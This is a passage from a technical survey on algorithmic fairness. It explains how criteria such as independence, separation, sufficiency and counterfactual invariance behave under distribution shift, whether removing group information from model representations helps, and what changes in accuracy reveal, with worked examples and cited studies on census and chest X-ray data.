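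Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult income data with an artificial group and artificial biases. When outcome and group determined who was in the sample, a score that used group was right for 87.7% of the sample and 85.7% of the full population, while a counterfactually invariant score was right for 86.1% of the sample and 86.6% of the full population. When features and group determined who was in the sample, the two scores' accuracy differed by only 0.01 percentage points in either population, as expected if group adds no information about outcome once the features are known.

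The invariant score is the average of the ordinary model's predictions with group set to each value in turn. Averaging removes the influence of group but does not generally produce the best invariant score. In the running example, it gives 0.61 for a positive signal, but the correct figure in the full population is 0.75. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 would not reveal the error.

Anthis and Veitch state that in each situation a score is counterfactually invariant if and only if it satisfies the matching criterion, which is too strong if taken literally. A score that uses only G is sufficient but depends entirely on group, and a constant score never depends on group but isn't sufficient when base rates differ. Their proof excludes these cases by assuming faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those that the causal structure implies. But a model that relies heavily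 on group can come close to the first case. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, conclude more generally that statistical independences imply nothing about how nearly a model is counterfactually invariant. In the first two situations, it is safer to use the matching criterion to rule out invariance, because a score that violates it can't be counterfactually invariant.

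### Which criteria survive which shifts

A developer who has chosen a criterion also needs to know whether it will still hold next year. The answer depends on which part of the distribution changes:

| What changes | Independence | Separation | Calibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Base rates, with P(X \| Y, G) fixed | Usually lost | Survives | Lost |
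| Features within groups, with P(Y \| X, G) fixed | Usually lost | Usually lost | Survives for the best score from X and G |

Asiaee and Aryan prove the results for independence and separation in the second row. If the features of positive and negative people in each group stay the same, so do a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates. The share of a group that it flags is π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR, which changes with the base rate π. An informative classifier can therefore satisfy independence both before and after the shift only if the share it flags changes by the same amount in both groups. In their simulations, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 regardless of how far the base rates moved, while the gap in flagged shares grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. Because they generated the data with P(X | Y, G) fixed, the simulations confirm the algebra but don't show that real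 shifts take this form.

A score can remain sufficient after a shift that makes it miscalibrated. When a group's odds of the outcome change by some factor, the odds at every score in that group change by the same factor, so a sufficient score stays sufficient if the factor is the same in both groups. For example, if the odds of a disease double for everyone, each score is too low by the same amount in both groups. If the odds double in only one group, sufficiency fails. Pfohl and colleagues reach a consistent result for skewed samples. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the best score from features and group is sufficient but not calibrated in the full population, and if inclusion also depends on group, even sufficiency is no longer guaranteed.

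Asiaee and Aryan use the same arithmetic to correct the scores, after estimating each group's new base rate without new outcome labels. After the reversal in the running example, 30% of group 1 has a positive signal. Since the signal is positive for 75% of positives and 25% of negatives, the base rate must be 10%. The group's prior odds have fallen from 9 to 1/9, so we divide its members' odds by 81. This changes a score of 0.96 to the correct value, 0.25.

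Jiang and Veitch build this kind of adjustment into the model. They write the log odds as the sum of a part shared by all populations and a part that can be refitted to each new population with a few labelled examples. The running example has this form. The signal adds or subtracts log 3, group membership adds or subtracts log 9, and only the sign of the group term changes after the reversal. Their training method encourages the model to split the two parts correctly but can't guarantee it.

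Both repairs fail if the features that accompany the outcome change along with its frequency, and Asiaee and Aryan's also requires knowing each person's group. Updating a classifier still requires choosing which criterion to satisfy. Asiaee and Aryan used their update to restore independence in a simulation where two groups' base rates, 30% and 50%, swapped. The gap between the groups in the share of people flagged fell from 11 percentage points to 2, but the gap in positive predictive value rose from 14 to 23.

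### What each choice costs

Invariance can make a score misleading within each group. In the running example's training population, a doctor who relied on the score from T alone would treat many healthy people in group 0 and miss many sick people in group 1. Parikh and colleagues found a similar problem on Adult when they forced a model's representation to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. The gap in error rates fell from 0.28 to 0.08, but the difference between the groups in how far the average score was from the actual rate grew from 2 to 15 percentage points.

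Sufficiency delays the loss of accuracy, and may avoid it altogether if the link between group and outcome is stable. In the running example, group and outcome agree for 90% of people in training. If the groups stay equal in size and their base rates converge at the same pace, the score that uses group has the lower average squared error until agreement falls below about 73%. A complete reversal would push agreement far below that point, but ordinary year-to-year drift may not reach it.

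A score that is invariant to one shift can also be vulnerable to another. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability when the distribution of groups changes. If group 1 grows from 50% to 80% of the population and nothing changes within either group, the score from T and G remains perfectly calibrated. The score from T alone becomes wrong, because the chance of the outcome given only a positive signal is now 90%.

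The choice therefore depends on why the base rates differ and whether the difference will last. Invariance would reduce accuracy without any benefit for breast cancer, because the gap in rates between men and women is lasting. But if women with pneumonia are overrepresented in one hospital's X-rays because of how it selected its patients, the gap may vanish at another hospital, and a score that relies on it would then mislead doctors there.

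## Ignoring group membership, and removing group information from a model

Before testing whether a classifier ignores group membership, an auditor has to decide what that means. It can refer to at least five properties, and a classifier can have some of them without the others. Developers often aim for one of these, a representation that contains no information about group membership. Trying to remove that information can make predictions much worse, and even if it succeeds, group membership may still influence them.

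### Five meanings of "ignores group"

- Group is not an input. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call this fairness through unawareness.
- Nobody can decode group from the model's representation, meaning predict it better than by guessing.
- The prediction would stay the same if the person's group were different.
- The model uses no feature that group affects and the outcome does not. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, give the example of skin colour in photographs of skin lesions.
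- Error rates are the same in every group, which is separation.

Leaving out the group column may achieve only the first of these if a proxy remains, such as applicants' first names in a hiring model.

In the running example, the score that uses only the signal T, which is equally reliable in both groups, has every property except the second. T is positive for 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 because positive outcomes are more common in group 1. Someone who guesses group from T will therefore be right 70% of the time, even though group has no influence on the score.

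Using group as an input can even remove its influence on the predictions. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of people's cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Let U be aggressiveness, with a variance of 1, and let G be 1 for members of that race, who make up half the drivers, and 0 for the rest, independently of U. Suppose the preference for red is X = U + G and the accident risk is Y = U.

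The best linear prediction from colour alone is 0.8 · X plus a constant, so a driver in group 1 gets a prediction 0.8 higher than an equally aggressive driver in group 0. If the insurer also uses race, the best prediction is X − G, which equals U, so the effect of race cancels out. Applying a single threshold to X − G is the same as using a threshold on X that is one unit higher for group 1, so a group-specific threshold can correct for the effect of group on a feature.

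Conversely, using group membership to set thresholds can remove group information from the decisions. Suppose a lender approves the top half of each group by credit score, and the median is 650 in group 1 and 600 in group 0. Both groups have the same approval rate, so knowing the decision doesn't help anyone guess an applicant's group. Yet an applicant with a score of 620 gets the loan only if they belong to group 0.

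Equal error rates across groups don't show that a classifier ignores group membership either. Suppose two medical tests are each right for 75% of people, whatever their group or outcome, and make mistakes independently. A classifier that uses the first test for group 1 and the second for group 0 has the same error rates in both groups. But the tests disagree for 37.5% of people, and each of these people would get a different decision if their recorded group were switched.

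Conversely, error rates can differ between groups even if group membership has no influence on the score. The earlier loan classifier uses only whether applicants have a steady income. If the groups differ in income only because of who applies, then changing an applicant's group would not change the score, but the classifier still violates separation, as we saw.

| Classifier | Group not an input | Group not decodable | Same prediction if group changed | No feature affected only by group | Equal error rates |
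|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name as a proxy for sex | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Signal T only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car colour only | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Car colour corrected for race | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Top half of each group by credit score | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A different test for each group | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Steady income only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

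In the table, we count the group column as a feature affected only by group. We also assume that group does not affect the outcome in the running example or the credit scores in the lending example. The data alone can't confirm such assumptions.

### Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance

Nobody can observe the same person in two groups, so the third property requires a causal model. Kusner and colleagues' model contains background factors U that group does not affect, and equations that determine everything else from U and group. A score S is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group g, every other group g′ and every value s,

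P(S_{G←g}(U) = s | X=x, G=g) = P(S_{G←g′}(U) = s | X=x, G=g).

The left side is the distribution of the person's score in their actual group. The right side is the distribution it would have if we changed their group and let the change affect everything that depends on it. Calculating the right side takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what we know about the person. If a driver in group 1 has X = 2, then U = 1.
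2. Change the group and keep the background factors fixed. The driver is now in group 0, still with U = 1.
3. Recalculate the features and the score. X falls to 1. The prediction from colour alone falls by 0.8, while the prediction from colour and race stays at 1.

Veitch and colleagues define counterfactual invariance more directly. Let X(g) be the features a person would have if their group were g. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(1)) = f(X(0)) for essentially everyone. The two definitions agree for a classifier that always gives the same score to the same inputs, because the left side of the formula above then puts all its probability on the actual score, so the right side must too.

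A score that depends only on variables that group membership does not affect is always counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues therefore propose estimating the background factors from a causal model and training the predictor on those estimates.

This requirement is very strict when group affects the outcome. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so a tumour on a scan is partly an effect of sex. A doctor who detected tumours perfectly would violate counterfactual fairness, because many of the women with tumours would not have had one if they had been men. Kusner and colleagues accept a similar conclusion for loans. They argue that if prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and default, a lender should not base decisions even on a perfect prediction of default. They also mention variants that allow group to influence the prediction through some causal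 paths but not others, which could permit the doctor to use the tumour.

### What the data can reveal about counterfactual invariance

Data about who belongs to which group can't always show whether a classifier is counterfactually invariant. Suppose that in the lending example, credit scores in group 1 are 50 points higher at every rank. Discrimination may lower the score of everyone in group 0 by 50 points. An applicant in group 0 with a score of 620 would then have scored 670 in group 1, and would have received the loan in either group. Alternatively, the groups may differ only in who applies to this lender. The same applicant would then have scored 620 in either group, and would have been refused in group 1. Both explanations fit the data, but the rule is counterfactually invariant only under the first.

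Veitch and colleagues prove that counterfactual invariance nevertheless implies an independence that an auditor can check. Which one depends on the causal structure:

| Causal structure | What a counterfactually invariant score must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The outcome affects the features | Separation |
| The features affect the outcome, and group and outcome share an unmeasured cause | Independence |
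| The features affect the outcome, and both group and outcome influence who is in the data | Separation |

An invariant score can depend only on the part of the features that group does not affect. In the first case, this part is connected to group only through the outcome, so the two are independent among people with the same outcome. In the second, the unaffected features and the shared cause both influence the outcome but are not connected to each other, so the score is independent of group in the whole population. Veitch and colleagues illustrate the second case with product reviews. Books might get more positive reviews than clothes, and people who buy books might be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Positive reviews would then be linked to helpfulness votes but not to, say, how clearly a reviewer writes.

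In the third case, selection links group to the unaffected features, again through the outcome. This case also requires the assumption that the features affected by group add nothing to the prediction once we know group and the unaffected features. The case that leads to sufficiency, described earlier, comes from the later work by Anthis and Veitch.

If the causal model is right, an invariant score must satisfy the matching independence criterion, but a score can satisfy the criterion and still depend on group, for two reasons. First, the criterion compares distributions, whereas invariance concerns individuals. The classifier that uses a different test for each group satisfies separation, yet changing each person's group would change more than a third of its decisions. Second, an unmeasured factor that affects both group and the features can hide the influence of group on the score.

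To test how well the criteria work in practice, Veitch and colleagues created an artificial group whose effect they could reverse. They altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews according to the group, and trained models to predict whether the reviewer gave a high rating. The rating affects the text, so the matching criterion is separation. A penalty for violating separation reduced the share of predictions that flipped when they switched the altered words to 1.4%. With a penalty for violating independence, the lowest share was 2.8%, and a penalty strong enough to make predictions stable greatly reduced accuracy.

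Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is a new criterion or is equivalent to independence. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies independence, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies independence counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence. The examples above suggest that the relationship between the two criteria depends on the causal structure. The score that uses only T is counterfactually invariant if group does not affect the outcome, but it violates independence. Approving the top half of each group satisfies independence, but is counterfactually fair only if group itself explains the difference in credit scores.

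### Whether it makes sense to change a person's group

A deeper objection is that nobody can say what it would mean to change a person's race or sex. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2018) argues that we couldn't switch a person's race while leaving the rest of their life as it was, because belonging to a race consists partly in occupying a certain social position. If we imagine a black defendant as white but keep his neighbourhood, schooling and arrest record, we may be keeping much of what being black involved for him. If we change those too, it's unclear in what sense he is still the same person.

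Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that applying counterfactual fairness requires choosing which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Parikh and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for medical images. Changing a patient's sex might also change their anatomy, their other diseases and how the disease looks, and the result depends on which of these we hold fixed.

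One reply is to change the input instead of the person. An auditor can swap the name on a job application or change the value in the group column, and it is clear what either change means. However, this test detects only the influence of what the auditor changed. The insurer that uses only car colour has no race column to change, so it would pass even though its prices depend on race.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that a causal model involves strong assumptions. A defender can say that writing them down at least lets others dispute them. This answers the complaint that the choices are hidden, but it doesn't answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because if there is no fact about what a defendant would have been like as a member of another race, no causal model of it can be correct.

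Makar and D'Amour cite Kohler-Hausmann and avoid the problem by requiring only risk invariance, which means that a model's average loss stays the same when the association between group and outcome changes. Risk invariance compares populations, so it requires no claim about what any individual would have been like in another group. However, the classifier with a different test for each group satisfies it while using everyone's group. Makar and D'Amour also assume that sex affects X-rays, which is still a causal claim about sex.

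### Removing group information from the representation

The second of the five properties is that the representation contains no group information. Many researchers have tried to make models ignore group membership by removing this information. Parikh and colleagues distinguish marginal invariance, which requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group, from class-conditional invariance, which requires this only among people with the same outcome.

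The score is calculated from the representation, so marginal invariance of the representation implies independence, and class-conditional invariance implies separation. When base rates differ, by the earlier impossibility results, marginal invariance is incompatible with sufficiency, and class-conditional invariance is compatible with it only if prediction is perfect. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, two groups can have the same share of flagged people even though their representations differ in ways that never affect the decision.

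Marginal invariance also puts a lower limit on the number of mistakes. If a group's base rate is π and a classifier flags a share q of the group, at least |q − π| of its members must receive the wrong decision. Independence makes q the same in both groups, so their error rates e₀ and e₁ satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

In the running example the base rates differ by 0.8. Any classifier that satisfies independence must therefore be wrong for at least 40% of people, even if it has perfect information about the outcome. A rule that uses only group membership is wrong for 10%.

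Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five tabular datasets (Adult, a Dutch census, American communities and crime, Taiwanese credit and COMPAS) and on two chest X-ray tasks, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They used the tabular data with its original base rates, with equalized base rates, and with 50% or 75% of the positive cases removed from the group with the lower base rate. For the X-rays, they removed half of the positive images of women. Training and test data had the same altered base rates.

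They aligned the groups' representations using fair normalizing flows, for a total of 1,800 runs on the tabular data, including the ordinary models. They then trained several separate models, called probes, to predict group from the representation. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

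The Dutch census task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation. After half the women with high-level occupations were removed from the data, the base rates were about 20% for women and 62% for men.

| Dutch census, altered base rates | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of the best probe for sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
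| The same among people with the same outcome | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Gap in share flagged | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Gap in calibration | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the gap in the share flagged, but it made the predictions much worse and greatly increased the other gaps. It also left sex slightly easier to predict among people with the same outcome. Far more men than women have high-level occupations in these data, so the two groups' representations can match overall only if the model represents men and women differently even when they have the same outcome.

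Class-conditional invariance had little effect on performance. The probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.68, but this doesn't mean the method failed, because people's outcomes alone predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.71 at these base rates. A model that predicts occupation well will inevitably contain about that much information about sex.

The results for ordinary training also support the earlier argument that a model needs group information to satisfy sufficiency when group helps predict the outcome. On Adult and the X-ray tasks, where probes predicted group with an AUROC of at least 0.93, the ordinary models' calibration gaps were 0.01 or 0.02. On the Dutch data, where the probe reached only 0.77, the gap was 0.22.

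Results varied more on other datasets. Marginal invariance lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data and widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the five datasets. But the gap narrowed on COMPAS, from 0.15 to 0.11, and roughly halved on both X-ray tasks, where AUROC fell by only 0.01. The base rates in the X-ray data differed by about 10 percentage points or less, and the probes could still partly recover sex. The calibration gap on the X-ray tasks rose from 0.01 to 0.10 for edema and to 0.07 for cardiomegaly.

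The size of the gaps also depends on the threshold. On Adult, marginal invariance produced an equalized-odds gap of 0.40 at the threshold that Parikh and colleagues chose, but only 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5, where the model flagged few people in either group. The class-conditional results are also inconsistent. The main results give an equalized-odds gap of 0.08 on Adult, while a run-by-run list gives 0.41 to 0.48. Probes recover much more group information in the listed runs, so these may come from a weaker setting of the method. For the Dutch data, the list gives an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.06 or 0.07. These figures would not change the conclusion about performance, but they would remove the improvement in error rates.

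In a separate test, Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates across groups and evaluated them on data with increasingly different base rates. Under marginal invariance, the gap between groups in the share flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, that gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, while the equalized-odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03. This pattern is expected algebraically, because removing positive cases at random keeps P(X | Y, G) fixed.

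No method removed all the group information while keeping useful predictions. The best marginal results on the tabular data had probe AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58, and those on the X-rays were above 0.6. Parikh and colleagues therefore advise considering the remaining group information when reading the fairness results.

More popular methods did worse. Adversarial training penalizes a model when a second network can predict group from the model's representation. After such training on the X-rays, probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Yet the equalized-odds gap for edema was only 0.03, so a small fairness gap is not evidence that a method has removed group information. Linear probes can also miss group information that remains. After one method had reduced them to near chance, nonlinear probes recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91. Parikh and colleagues suggest that some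 earlier studies found removal beneficial because their methods had not actually removed the information. They recommend limiting group information to what accurate, robust and fair prediction requires, instead of trying to eliminate it.

### Encoding group and using it

A probe shows that a representation contains group information, but not that the model uses it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The usual probe keeps a trained network fixed, replaces its final layer and trains the new layer to predict group. The new layer can combine the features differently from the layer it replaced. Suppose the representation contains two independent, normally distributed numbers, a and b, with equal variance. If disease depends on a + b and race on a − b, a probe can recover race perfectly,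 although race is irrelevant to the disease prediction. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

That comparison holds only for the final layer. An earlier layer could use group membership and then discard it. For example, a lending model might convert credit scores to ranks within each group. The resulting representation reveals nothing about group membership, but the model used everyone's group to calculate the ranks. So a negative result doesn't show that the model as a whole ignored group membership.

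Glocker and colleagues also examined whether unequal error rates are evidence that a model uses group membership. They trained models on two collections of chest X-rays, with 127,118 and 183,207 scans, and set one threshold for all patients so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. For the label "no finding", meaning the scan shows no disease, the false positive rate for black patients was 23% in one collection and 25% in the other. The rates were nearly the same when each collection was tested with a model trained on the other, although the two contain very different mixes of patients. This suggests the unequal error rates came largely from the test patients.

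They then resampled the test sets to give the racial groups equal sizes, similar ages and the same disease prevalence. The false positive rates for black patients fell to 20% and 21%. Changing prevalence alone can't alter a group's error rates if P(X | Y, G) stays fixed, so the improvement probably came from age or other differences among patients with the same label. For another label, fluid around the lungs, the differences largely remained. Resampling can rule out some explanations for unequal error rates, but any remaining differences could still have causes other than the use of race.

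Comparing models trained on different labels gives better evidence of use. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, relabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group as negative, imitating doctors who underdiagnose that group. What a model learns from such data depends on how clearly an image x reveals group:

P(Y | x) = Σ_g P(Y | x, G=g) · P(G=g | x).

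If the image reveals group membership, the model can learn the biased labels for one group and the correct labels for the other. Otherwise, it learns a mixture of the two and applies it to everyone.

Across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, the AUROC for predicting group ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. The false labels did not significantly reduce accuracy where the AUROC was below 0.9. Where it was higher, accuracy fell mainly for the underdiagnosed group. Models trained on the false labels also encoded more group information where the images contained more of it, while models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two.

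So a model may encode group more strongly when group helps predict its labels. But the lack of a significant relationship across eleven cases is weak evidence that the other models ignored group. Parikh and colleagues found that an ordinary edema model trained with natural base rates encoded sex strongly, with a probe AUROC of 0.96. The study also shows that a biased model can have small fairness gaps. If the images do not reveal group, enough false labels can harm every group about equally.

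In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models that detect disease in X-rays and in images of eyes and skin encode substantial information about age, race and sex. They concluded that this encoding leads to fairness gaps. But when base rates differ between groups, an accurate model will usually both encode group membership and have unequal error rates, even if the disease itself is the only information it has about group.

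*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking whether fairness metrics vary with how strongly models encode an attribute. This is more informative than a single probe, but when the encoding changes, other things about the model may change too. In Parikh and colleagues' adversarial experiments, some fairness gaps shrank because the models had become worse at diagnosis.

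Even if a model uses group membership, removing the information helps only under certain conditions. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call removal effective if it eliminates group information that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if the representation keeps everything in the features that helps predict the outcome in the test data. They assume that ordinary training encodes only what is useful for prediction. Removal can then be effective only if group-related features help predict the outcome in training, beyond what the other features explain, and harmless only if they don't help in the test data. They conclude that removal can't be both effective and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. This explains why such methods have rarely beaten ordinary training on standard benchmarks.

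A change in distribution is necessary for removal to be both effective and harmless, but not sufficient. Suppose a classifier trained on the running example will be used in a hospital where both groups have a base rate of 50%. The best score there uses only T. Marginal invariance in training would prevent the representation from keeping T intact, because T is positive for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. Class-conditional invariance would allow the representation to keep T, because T has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome.

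## When accuracy on shifted data reveals the use of group membership

A probe can't show whether a model uses the group information it contains, so an auditor may prefer to check how the model's accuracy changes on a population like the reversed one in the running example. An auditor who takes a collapse in accuracy to mean that the classifier relied on group membership, or stable accuracy to mean that it didn't, is making assumptions that can't be confirmed from the accuracy figures. A change in accuracy more directly indicates that the classifier's error rates differ between groups, but accuracy on a single reversed population can stay the same even when they do.

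### Accuracy as a weighted average

Two groups and two outcomes divide a population into four cells. Suppose that P(X | Y, G) is the same in the training and test populations. As we saw, a fixed classifier then keeps its error rates in each group, so its accuracy within each cell stays the same too. For positive members of group g this accuracy is the group's true positive rate, TPR_g, and for negative members it is 1 − FPR_g. Overall accuracy in a population Q is the average of the four figures, weighted by the share of people in each cell:

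Accuracy(Q) = Q(G=1, Y=1) · TPR₁ + Q(G=1, Y=0) · (1 − FPR₁) + Q(G=0, Y=1) · TPR₀ + Q(G=0, Y=0) · (1 − FPR₀).

Only the shares depend on the population. In the running example, the reversal lowers the share of each cell where group and outcome agree from 45% to 5%, and raises the share of each of the other two from 5% to 45%. Subtracting the accuracy before the reversal from the accuracy after it gives

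change in accuracy = −0.4 · [(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (FPR₁ − FPR₀)].

A classifier that uses only the signal T has the same error rates in both groups, so its accuracy is 75% before and after the reversal. If a classifier uses only group membership, it flags everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Both differences in the formula are then 1, and accuracy falls by 80 points, from 90% to 10%. This classifier is also the most accurate one in the training population, because T is too weak to outweigh the evidence from group membership.

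We can check all sixteen possible rules in the same way. Within each group, a rule can flag nobody, flag everybody, follow the signal T or do the opposite of T. The reversal lowers the accuracy of five rules, raises the accuracy of five others and leaves six unchanged. Four of those six treat both groups alike. The other two follow T in one group and do the opposite in the other, so they depend heavily on group, yet they are right for 50% of people in both populations. The only rule with a stable accuracy above 50% is the one that follows T in both groups. With richer features, there are many more ways for a rule to use group and still have good, stable accuracy.

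A more general formula covers any two populations with the same overall base rate π. Let a be the share of positive people who belong to group 1, and b the share of negative people who do. If these shares change by Δa and Δb, then

change in accuracy = π · Δa · (TPR₁ − TPR₀) − (1 − π) · Δb · (FPR₁ − FPR₀).

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, derive the equivalent formula for average loss. They use it to bound how much worse a model can do in a shifted population than in one where group and outcome are independent.

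Researchers often construct a shifted population by resampling or reweighting their original test data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, for example, reports tests on the Adult and COMPAS data that weight each person by group. Reweighting by group and outcome keeps P(X | Y, G) fixed by construction, but the resulting accuracy adds no information beyond the accuracies for the four combinations of group and outcome. An auditor who knows everyone's group and outcome can report those four figures directly. Data from a different population can provide new information, but P(X | Y, G) may have changed too.

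### Risk invariance

Makar and D'Amour analyse risk invariance in their pneumonia example, where Y is pneumonia, X is the chest X-ray and G is the patient's sex. They make three causal assumptions:

- Pneumonia and sex both affect the image. They are correlated, but neither causes the other. The correlation might come from how a hospital selects its patients.
- Pneumonia affects the image only through certain features, X*, which sex does not affect.
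- The image contains enough information to recover X* exactly.

In the running example, X consists of T and G, and X* is T.

Under these assumptions, four distributions describe a population: P(Y), P(X* | Y), P(X | X*, G) and P(G | Y). Makar and D'Amour hold the first three fixed and let P(G | Y) vary. The resulting family contains the training population, the reversed population and a balanced population in which group and outcome are independent. A model is risk invariant if its average loss is the same on every population in the family. Makar and D'Amour prove three results about such models.

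The first is that separation implies risk invariance. Let R_gy be the model's average loss among people in group g with outcome y. This loss is the same in every population of the family, because P(X | Y, G) is. The overall loss is therefore

P(Y=1) · [P(G=1 | Y=1) · R₁₁ + P(G=0 | Y=1) · R₀₁] + P(Y=0) · [P(G=1 | Y=0) · R₁₀ + P(G=0 | Y=0) · R₀₀].

Under separation, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so R₁₁ = R₀₁ and R₁₀ = R₀₀. Each bracket is then an average of two equal numbers, so changing the weights has no effect. Makar and D'Amour use log loss, but the argument works for any loss that depends only on the score and the outcome, including the share of wrong decisions.

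The second result is that the best risk-invariant model satisfies separation. In the balanced population, sex is unrelated to pneumonia, so once we know X*, nothing else in the image helps to predict it. The best model there is therefore E[Y | X*], the expected outcome given X*. This model has the same loss throughout the family because the joint distribution of X* and Y is the same throughout. No other risk-invariant model can have a lower loss anywhere, since it would also have a lower loss in the balanced population, where E[Y | X*] is the best. E[Y | X*] satisfies separation because, among people with the same outcome, X* has the same distribution in both sexes. In the running example, this model uses T alone and gives a score of 0.75 or 0.25.

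The third result is an instance of the earlier conflict between independence and separation. The best risk-invariant model violates independence in every population of the family where group and outcome are correlated, if its average score differs between people with positive and negative outcomes. In the training population, for example, the score from T averages 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. A developer who makes these averages equal cannot use the best risk-invariant model.

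Whether fairness reduces accuracy, as is usually claimed, can depend on the population. Separation reduces accuracy in the running example's training population, where the signal-only rule is right for 75% of people and the group-only rule for 90%. But the group-only rule is right only as often as group and outcome agree, so the signal-only rule is more accurate in any population of the family where they agree for less than 75% of people. In the worst case, where everyone in group 0 is positive and everyone in group 1 is negative, the group-only rule is always wrong.

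A developer who doesn't know which population comes next may want the lowest worst-case loss. Veitch and colleagues prove that the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest training loss achieves this, under two main conditions. Both outcomes must occur in every group, and the features that group affects must add nothing to the prediction once we know group and the unaffected features. If they do add something, a model that ignores them discards information useful in every population.

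All of this depends on the causal assumptions, and relying on the wrong ones can reduce accuracy. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that invariant risk minimization was less accurate than ordinary training on a version of Colored MNIST in which the label causes the image.

### What constant accuracy implies

Makar and D'Amour's first result is that separation implies risk invariance. For accuracy, the converse also holds. If a classifier's accuracy is the same throughout the family, its error rates are equal across groups. When two populations differ only in a, the share of positive people who belong to group 1, the general formula gives a difference in accuracy of π · Δa · (TPR₁ − TPR₀), which is zero only if the true positive rates are equal. Likewise, when only b differs, accuracy is the same only if the false positive rates are equal.

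*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* contains a closely related theorem by Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon. It considers the true and false positive rates of the whole population separately, and states that a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly when neither rate depends on the mix of groups among people with the same outcome. The largest possible change in each rate equals the gap between the groups. For accuracy, it follows that the difference between the best and worst populations in the family is

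π · |TPR₁ − TPR₀| + (1 − π) · |FPR₁ − FPR₀|.

If both gaps are at most 2 percentage points, no change in the link between group and outcome can move accuracy by more than 2 points.

The converse fails for the average loss of a score. Suppose every positive person in group 1 has a score of 0.5, while half of those in group 0 score 0.9 and half score 0.3. The average squared error is 0.25 in both groups, so changing the mix of groups among positive people doesn't affect the loss. But the score distributions differ, and so do their averages (0.5 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 0). Makar and D'Amour describe separation and risk invariance as nearly equivalent in practice, but an auditor can't infer separation from a constant loss.

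Testing a classifier on three populations can be enough to show whether its accuracy is the same across the whole family. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) explains that a model's average loss is linear in the distribution of the data. A model with equal losses in two populations therefore has the same loss in any mixture of them, and in any population further along the line through them. With the overall base rate fixed, a and b locate each population on a plane. If accuracy is equal at three points that do not lie on one line, it is equal everywhere on the plane.

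Common test designs don't meet this requirement. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (*DeconDTN-Toolkit*, 2026) study models that learn to associate an outcome with the source of the data, such as a particular hospital. In their main design, half of all cases are positive and half come from each source. They vary the outcome from about ten times as common in one source as in the other to a tenth as common. Fixing the overall base rate and group sizes leaves only one quantity to vary, so all the populations lie on one line. Overall accuracy can then reveal only the sum of the two gaps, (TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (FPR₁ − FPR₀), however many populations the auditor tests. Tan and colleagues instead report accuracy in the worst-served group, which can expose differences that cancel out in the overall figure. The six test populations in Makar and D'Amour's X-ray experiment also lie on one line.

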